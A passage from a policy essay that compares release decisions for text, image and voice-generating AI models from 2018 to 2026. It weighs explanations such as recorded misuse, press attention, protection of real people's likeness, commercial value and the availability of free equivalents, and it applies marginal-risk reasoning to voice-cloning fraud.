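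Propaganda written by AI seems to persuade people who read it. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 Americans about claims from real propaganda campaigns. About 24 per cent of people who had read nothing about a claim agreed with it, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 44 per cent of those who read an article by GPT-3. A model from 2020 was therefore already almost as persuasive as professional propagandists, at least among people asked to read the article. Propagandists still have to get people to read their work, and text generators help much less with that.

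OpenAI's reports describe in detail how some campaigns work, but they cover only its own models, so we cannot use them to tell whether closed models attract more abuse than open ones.

### Comparing text, images and voice

Marchal and colleagues offer the most direct comparison, because they applied one method to every kind of output. For each case, they recorded what the abusers did and which kinds of output the abusers used. Some cases counted more than once, so the 191 cases produced 258 entries.

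| What people did | Images | Text | Audio | Video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonated a real person | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 | 56 |
| Created fake people or accounts | 17 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 48 |
| Produced or spread content in bulk | 15 | 24 | 4 | 1 | 44 |
| Faked evidence, documents or events | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 34 |
| Made sexual material of adults | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 24 |
| Made child sexual abuse material | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
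| Other | 14 | 19 | 7 | 2 | 42 |
| Total | 86 | 78 | 51 | 43 | 258 |

Audio accounts for about a fifth of the entries, well behind images and text, but for half of the impersonation entries. More than half of the audio entries are impersonation. On this evidence, people misused voice generators no more than other generators, but for a narrower purpose that depends on copying a particular person.

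In nearly nine in ten of the cases, people used a generator's ordinary abilities rather than attacking the system. Most required little technical skill, as did the later abuse of Grok.

The researchers warn that relying on press reports distorts their results. Journalists prefer sensational stories, so a fake recording of a president is more newsworthy than a thousand generated product reviews. Abuse that nobody notices does not reach the press. These biases probably make misuse of text generators look less common than it is. They could make voice misuse look either more or less common, since the press eagerly covers fake politicians but rarely hears about fraud that a company has concealed.

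The search terms may also have led Marchal and colleagues to miss some voice cases. They looked for articles that mentioned text and image generators by name, including GPT, Claude, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, but their list contained no specialised speech generator. They also searched for "deepfake", which would have caught many voice cases.

A count of news stories also cannot show whether a lab restricted a model because of the abuse or because of the publicity. Records that do not depend on journalists, such as the IWF's assessments or a company's logs, are better for separating the two.

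Counting incidents can give very different results from counting individual images or videos. Sexual material of adults makes up 9 per cent of the entries in this collection, while pornography made up 96 per cent of Deeptrace's videos. These figures do not contradict each other, because a newspaper may write one story about a website that hosts thousands of videos. The OECD's monitor likewise has a single entry for about 3 million Grok images, which would count as one incident, the same as one phone call in a cloned voice.

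## Testing the explanations against the release decisions

Developers named a possible harm in 15 of the 16 release decisions below, including several in which they let anyone download the model. Warnings were therefore a poor guide to what a developer would release, and the availability of similar free models was a better one.

| Date | Developer and model | Output | What outsiders first got | Hazard the developer named | Misuse known at the time | Free equivalent |
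|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google's cloning system | Cloned speech | Paper and samples | Impersonation | None with cloned voices | No |
| February 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | Text | Weights of the smallest version | Fake news, impersonation, abuse, spam | Only with older tools | No |
| September 2019 | Salesforce, CTRL | Text | Weights | Malicious use in general | None found with GPT-2 | Yes |
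| April 2020 | OpenAI, Jukebox | Songs with vocals | Weights | Bias, intellectual property | None | Apparently not |
| June 2020 | OpenAI, GPT-3 | Text | API access by approval | Spam, harassment, deception | Little with GPT-2 | No |
| April 2022 | OpenAI, DALL-E 2 | Images | Hosted access for about 200 people | Deception, bias | Face-swap pornography | No |
| May 2022 | Google, Imagen | Images | Paper and samples | Misuse, offensive training data | Face-swap pornography | No |
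| August 2022 | Stability AI, Stable Diffusion | Images | Weights | Impersonation, disinformation, sexual content | Face-swap pornography | No |
| January 2023 | Microsoft, VALL-E | Cloned speech | Paper and samples | Impersonation | A few frauds | Only weaker ones |
| June 2023 | Meta, Voicebox | Cloned speech | Paper and samples | Misuse in general | Frauds, abuse of ElevenLabs | Only weaker ones |
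| July 2023 | Meta, Llama 2 | Text | Weights | Harmful output | Spam and false articles | Yes |
| November 2023 | OpenAI, Voice Engine | Speech | API access to preset voices | Impersonation (named in 2024) | Frauds, abuse of ElevenLabs | Only weaker ones |
| August 2025 | Microsoft, VibeVoice-TTS | Cloned speech | Weights and code | Impersonation, fraud, disinformation | Frauds, Biden robocall | Yes |
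| December 2025 | Microsoft, VibeVoice-Realtime | Speech | Weights without the cloning component | Misuse in general | Abuse of VibeVoice-TTS | Yes |
| 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen3-TTS | Cloned speech | Weights | None | Frauds, Biden robocall | Yes |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Text and code | Access for selected organisations | Hacking | Hacking with older models | No |

Developers published weights in all five cases where a free equivalent existed, though Microsoft left the cloning component out of VibeVoice-Realtime. In the other eleven cases, only OpenAI (Jukebox) and Stability AI (Stable Diffusion) published their full models at the start. We would expect this pattern if labs release a model once withholding it no longer protects anybody.

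But the pattern depends on what counts as an equivalent. In 2023 people could already clone voices with the free programs YourTTS and Tortoise, though less convincingly. If those count, VALL-E, Voicebox and Voice Engine also had equivalents, and developers published weights in only five of the eight cases where an equivalent existed. These are also well-documented decisions, not a random sample.

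Misuse explains the decisions less well. Between 2018 and 2025, reported abuse of cloned voices grew from nothing to several large frauds and a robocall that imitated a president's voice. If labs had restricted the most abused abilities, they should have become stricter about voice cloning. Microsoft instead went from releasing a paper and samples to releasing the weights.

Recorded misuse explains several reversals. ElevenLabs, Microsoft, OpenAI and X all tightened their rules after people abused their products. It is harder to find a lab that restricted a model because people had abused a competitor's. The best candidate is Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox, five months after people abused ElevenLabs' product, but Meta did not cite a specific incident.

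### Pairs of decisions within one lab

Meta withheld Voicebox, and 32 days later it released Llama 2. The company had the same management and faced the same news in both months, so a general change of policy or scare about AI can't explain the difference. But unlike Llama 2, Voicebox could imitate real people and was well ahead of the free alternatives, so we can't tell from this pair whether Meta was worried about imitation or was holding back whatever others could not yet copy. The models also had different purposes, since Meta wanted businesses to build on Llama 2 and presented Voicebox as research.

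When Meta released speech models with fixed voices in May 2023, free software that read text aloud in a fixed voice was already common. Ease of copying therefore fits this decision too, so the release can't be used to choose between the explanations.

OpenAI published Jukebox, which sang in the style of real artists, but six weeks later kept GPT-3, which wrote text, to itself. These decisions count against any simple rule that labs fear voices more than text or always restrict imitation. They don't show whether OpenAI acted from profit or caution, because Jukebox was so slow that it was of little use to customers or criminals, while GPT-3 was useful to both.

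Microsoft made both VALL-E and VibeVoice-TTS, and both clone voices, so the kind of output cannot explain why it withheld the first and published the second. The main difference is that VibeVoice-TTS came 31 months later, and other developers published good cloning models in between. The ease-of-copying explanation fits this well, but a different research team or a new attitude to open models at Microsoft would also fit.

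Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime about three months after removing the code for VibeVoice-TTS, and left out the voice-cloning component. Free cloning tools were at least as easy to get as before, so a lab that cared only about whether substitutes existed would have released that component again. Little had changed in those months except that Microsoft had found people abusing its model, so this pair is the most informative test of whether recorded misuse explains release decisions.

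### Press attention before and after the decisions

Press attention can explain a restriction only if it came first and concerned the danger in question. Before OpenAI withheld GPT-2, attention to fake content was already growing. The word "disinformation" began to appear on CNN, MSNBC and Fox News in November 2016, became more frequent in 2019 and took off in 2020, according to GDELT Project's *How Is The Term "Disinformation" Being Covered On Television News?*

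Deepfakes entered the news at the beginning of 2018. In *Conjecturing fearful futures*, Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021) analysed 387 English-language news stories about deepfakes from the following 18 months. The stories were rarely about incidents that had already happened. Journalists mostly described specific but imaginary disasters, which Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson call "conjectured specificity". OpenAI's list of imagined abuses of GPT-2 has much the same form, and its announcement mentioned deepfakes, so the coverage may well have influenced how OpenAI described the danger.

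Public alarm about disinformation and deepfakes is less convincing as the cause of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Brundage and colleagues held their workshop on malicious uses of AI in February 2017, months before the first deepfakes, though shortly after the word "disinformation" had reached cable news. OpenAI also loosened its restrictions after a scare. In spring 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread widely online after someone slowed it down to make her seem drunk. Poynter (2019), a journalism institute, described "a panic in the media" that continued into June, about manipulated videos and the 2020 election. In August OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 more than twice as large as the one it had published in May.

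OpenAI itself generated much of the attention to GPT-2. It gave a few journalists access to the full model, and later spoke about its approach at conferences and in Congress, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Researchers choose which publications to promote with media campaigns, as *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out. The headlines came after OpenAI announced the original restriction, so they can't have caused it. They could have affected what OpenAI did next, since it introduced the term "staged release" only after critics complained that it had no plan.

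The alarm about deepfakes seems to have had little effect on what most audio-model researchers wrote in their papers. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (Barnett, 2023) reviewed 171 research papers from the five years to January 2023. Only 16, or 9 per cent, discussed any possible harm to society, while 65 per cent mentioned a benefit. None of the 15 papers from 2018 discussed a harm, and only one of the 34 from 2019 did. Barnett's search evidently missed some relevant work, since the 16 papers include neither Google's 2018 cloning paper nor VALL-E's, both of which warn about impersonation.

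Attention was much higher in 2023. Worldwide Google searches for "deepfakes" had been fairly frequent since the summer of 2022 and peaked in early 2023, according to Hive Mind's *Technological sophistication and the difficulty of detecting deepfakes*. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion as this interest grew. News coverage of AI in general also increased after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that some outlets had hardly covered AI before then. At most of the outlets studied, half to three quarters of later AI articles mentioned ChatGPT.

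Meta's releases in mid-2023 are difficult to reconcile with the idea that labs restricted whatever the public was worried about. ChatGPT was best known for writing text, so public attention to it should have made labs most cautious about text. Meta also had a further reason for caution. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in early June two American senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to express concern about how Meta had released LLaMA. Meta then withheld its voice model, but in July it released Llama 2 on easier terms than LLaMA.

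For voice cloning, the available measures of attention are poor. *2026 Deepfakes Guide and Statistics*, a commercial guide, reports that searches for "free voice cloning software" rose by 120 per cent between July 2023 and 2024. That rise began after Meta had withheld Voicebox, so it can't explain that decision. It also measures demand more than alarm, because people who search for free software want to use it. The Biden robocall drew attention to cloning only after OpenAI had restricted Voice Engine to preset voices, so it can explain at most the cautious wording of OpenAI's March 2024 announcement.

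#### News reports as a measure of misuse

Recorded misuse and press attention are hard to separate because people outside the labs learn about most misuse from the news. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how closely news-based records follow reality. They used self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. They compared the monthly number of collisions with the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports. The correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

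Records of deepfakes are probably no better, since nobody has to report them. The database held 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, with very few before 2023 and a surge that year. When Abraham and colleagues adjusted the numbers for Google searches and the popularity of deepfake software, the increase appeared to begin in March 2022. They measured popularity by the "stars" that programmers give to projects on GitHub, which are a crude measure of how many people used the software.

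Abraham and colleagues also describe how a claim can gain authority as it spreads. In 2026 a blog post by the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale. A lab that reads such coverage may sincerely believe it is responding to evidence of misuse.

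### Whether labs restricted imitation of real people

Voice Engine is a better test than any pair of models because OpenAI made opposite decisions about the same model, selling its speech in preset voices but withholding voice cloning. Commercial interest favoured selling cloning too, and so did the ease with which others could copy it, since ElevenLabs already sold voice cloning. The best remaining explanations are that OpenAI wanted to protect people from being imitated or to avoid their complaints and lawsuits.

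Those two motives are difficult to tell apart, and both probably contributed. The Illinois law on voiceprints explains where Meta and xAI offered cloning better than it explains why they asked speakers for consent everywhere else. OpenAI's proposed list of forbidden voices would protect celebrities and politicians, the people most able to cause legal trouble, but OpenAI's consent check also protects people who can't afford a lawyer.

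Some older decisions fit the likeness explanation too. In 2016 researchers presented Face2Face, which transfers one person's facial expressions onto a video of someone else in real time, but they did not share the code. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) reports that by 2019 the video company Synthesia worked only with clients it had vetted, and Lyrebird made users read out particular phrases before it would clone a voice. NVIDIA, by contrast, published StyleGAN, which produced invented faces.

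Some researchers withheld their code but still published their methods. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) calls it "astounding how unquestioningly" researchers had published papers on making fake videos, even though many groups did not release their code. Many academics leave code unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as the work of tidying it up, so Face2Face's unreleased code is only modest evidence of concern about likeness.

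The likeness explanation does not account for text models that labs withhold because of the risk of spam or hacking. GPT-2 remains the clearest counterexample, and GPT-3 and Claude Mythos Preview do not fit the explanation either.

The explanation is incomplete even for audio. In two of the papers in Barnett's review, the researchers said they would withhold a model or its code because of possible misuse. One paper described Guided-TTS 2, a voice-cloning model that needed ten seconds of speech. The other described a model that turned written descriptions into music, whose developers worried about "potential misappropriation of creative content". Warnings were also about equally common in papers on speech (10 of 103) and music (8 of 77).

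There are also exceptions in the other direction, since Stability AI, Alibaba and James Betker, the programmer who built Tortoise, all published models that could imitate real people. The likeness explanation therefore works best for the narrower question of what companies restrict when they control access to a speech or image generator. They tend to put the strictest limits on copying real people. Other factors determine whether a company keeps control of the model in the first place.

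### Commercial value, ease of copying and staff culture

Commercial value explains why OpenAI sold GPT-3 instead of giving it away, and may explain why Mistral kept Voxtral's encoder. But we can predict little from it without knowing what a company sells, as Stability AI's open release showed. Some decisions went against the company's apparent interest. OpenAI had already set prices for voice cloning when it postponed the launch in March 2024. Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS even though its cloud business sold a similar capability.

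Labs have acknowledged that ease of copying matters. OpenAI considered how soon others could build an equivalent when deciding whether to release the second version of GPT-2. In a 2019 statement quoted by Ovadya and Whittlestone, Google listed the "nature and uniqueness" of the work among the factors it considered before sharing research. This explanation fits the table well, with two notable exceptions. Google kept Imagen closed after Stable Diffusion came out, and OpenAI withheld voice cloning while ElevenLabs sold it. When a substitute is already available, another release does less harm to the public, but the developer still risks its reputation.

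Staff culture may explain why OpenAI worried about GPT-2 when there was so little evidence of misuse. A survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that those who knew more about AI safety or gave it higher priority were more likely to support ethical review before publication. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic, which withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Staff seem to have brought this caution with them from OpenAI, but Mythos could find real software flaws, so a lab with a different culture might have withheld it too.

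A lab's culture does not explain why it treated its own models differently from one another. Clark had also given feedback on Jukebox, which OpenAI published without a warning about impersonation. The contrast between Microsoft's researchers and its cloud business suggests that staff attitudes, if they matter, probably matter at the level of teams.

### When publication helps defenders

Why a lab made a decision is a separate question from whether the decision was sensible. Lyrebird, Salesforce and the students who copied GPT-2 all argued that openness would make people safer. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, trace much of the argument about text generators to responsible disclosure in computer security. They think disclosure works well for software because attackers have a good chance of finding a flaw by themselves, programmers can often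 write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Publishing the method gave building owners no cheap fix, because they would have had to replace the locks. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, because knowing how to build a bomb does little to help people survive a nuclear attack.

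Shevlane and Dafoe therefore compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It is greatest in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where people are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Defenders gain if they did not already know about the threat, if more people start working on it, and if they can find a solution and get others to adopt it.

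Voice cloning does badly on the last of these points. Shevlane and Dafoe use the faked call to the British energy company as an example. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be fixed with a software update. Families have to adopt new habits one household at a time, whereas a bank or a company can change its rules centrally.

Better detectors would help only if someone could use them during a call. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that this might require monitoring private conversations and a lot of computing power, and that the detectors would sometimes flag real people as fakes. Publishing Voicebox could have helped researchers build detectors, but Meta could have served the same purpose by giving the model to selected researchers, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

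Who benefits from a voice-cloning model depends on what its developer publishes. A paper is most useful to skilled engineers who lacked the central idea. The weights also help people who can run a program but cannot afford to train a model, and a simple website helps almost everyone. Microsoft and Meta published papers on VALL-E and Voicebox but withheld the weights, which helped other developers much more than ordinary fraudsters.

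Awareness can also help both criminals and the people trying to stop them, though Lyrebird's founders counted only the good it could do. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe an "attention hazard", in which publicity gives criminals an idea they had not considered. But the same publicity may be needed to persuade telephone companies to make caller IDs harder to fake, which would hinder phone scams whether or not they use cloned voices.

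Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a line of research by what it is likely to become, not by the flaws of one model. Following this advice would have changed some of the arguments for releasing voice models. For example, Google's reassurance in 2018 that software could detect its cloned voices relied on such flaws.

They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and say a researcher should ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This makes sense when other labs are likely to follow, as Hugging Face and AI21 Labs did for a while after OpenAI withheld GPT-2. It is less persuasive for voice cloning, because several developers had published models by 2025, and withholding one more would have hurt patients who needed a voice while protecting hardly anyone.

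### The marginal risk of a public cloning model

Kapoor and colleagues put substitutes at the centre of their analysis. They propose six steps for estimating how much risk a model with public weights adds. Here is how the steps apply to Voicebox in June 2023, if Meta had published it:

1. **Identify the threat.** A criminal copies the voice of a relative or manager from an online video and asks the victim for money by phone.
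2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Imposter scams already cost Americans more than a billion dollars a year, mostly without cloned voices. ElevenLabs had been selling cloning to the public for five months.
3. **Consider the existing defences.** A victim could call back on a known number, and a bank could question an unusual transfer. ElevenLabs could close an abuser's account.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Voicebox produced better clones than free software did. Unlike a paid service, it would have required no account or payment and left the developer no record of what people made with it.
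5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.** Calling back would still have worked. Detectors would have become less reliable because a forger could alter the model.
6. **State the assumptions.** The answer depends on how many criminals would have bothered to install the software, and on how soon someone else would have published an equivalent.

On this analysis, Voicebox would have added little for a fraudster willing to pay $5 for a convincing clone, but more for one who needed to leave no trace or make thousands of calls. Since voice cloning was already on sale, the main addition would have been impunity. Nobody appears to have measured how much criminals valued that.

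Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse and found only one complete analysis, which concerned AI-generated child sexual abuse material. For voice-cloning scams, they assessed the paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone, which described the threat and its assumptions clearly but only partly covered the other four steps. In particular, it hardly compared open models with closed ones. This is a mild criticism, because Ovadya and Whittlestone were setting out options for releasing research and had not tried to measure the risk.

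Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable added risk from open image generators, which people had used to make sexual pictures of specific people. Companies that ran closed generators could block such requests, but users of open generators could easily remove the safeguards. The difference between open and closed models was smaller for voice cloning, because several companies sold it without checking that the speaker had agreed. Publishing weights adds less risk when the paid alternatives have weak safeguards, which is a reason both to worry less about the weights and to improve those safeguards.

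Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risk and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison made on the day of release may become outdated as people modify the model, and that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in 2025 were an exception. For most of the decisions in the table, the developer named a hazard without estimating how much the release would add to it.

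### Why low recorded fraud is hard to interpret

The FBI recorded roughly $5 million in losses to distress scams for 2025. People who think the labs exaggerated the danger and people who think their restrictions worked can both cite this figure, because it helps measure only the fraud that happened. To estimate the harm Meta prevented by withholding Voicebox, we would also need to know how much fraud would have happened if it had published the weights.

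If restrictions kept fraud low, cloning tools should have been hard to get, and before 2022 the good ones were. Restrictions may have helped in those years, but good cloning models were also expensive and difficult to build, which would have kept most criminals from using them anyway.

That argument does not work for later years, because a fraudster who could not get Voicebox or Voice Engine had plenty of alternatives. Those restrictions therefore cannot be the main reason recorded fraud was low in 2025.

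Other reasons are more plausible. Ovadya and Whittlestone say that before a new ability causes lasting harm, criminals have to learn about it, manage to use it, and find that it pays well enough to continue. By 2025 the first two stages were easy. The third is doubtful for many scams, because a caller has to spend time on each victim, while a text message can reach thousands. The recorded figure is also too low because it leaves out clones that victims don't recognise or report.

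Low fraud does not show that the labs' warnings were false. Google, Microsoft and Meta wrote that people could misuse cloned voices, including for impersonation, and people did. The companies did not predict how much money criminals would steal. The warnings also covered harms that do not appear in fraud statistics, such as the clips of celebrities reading racist texts and the fake call from Biden.

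The figures give more reason to doubt that withholding one model helps when similar ones are on sale, but that conclusion applies only to the tools and scams of the time. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that an ability criminals have hardly used may be close to causing harm or far from it. The need for human callers is one of the most likely reasons criminals have preferred text, and a program that could hold thousands of convincing phone conversations at once would remove that need.
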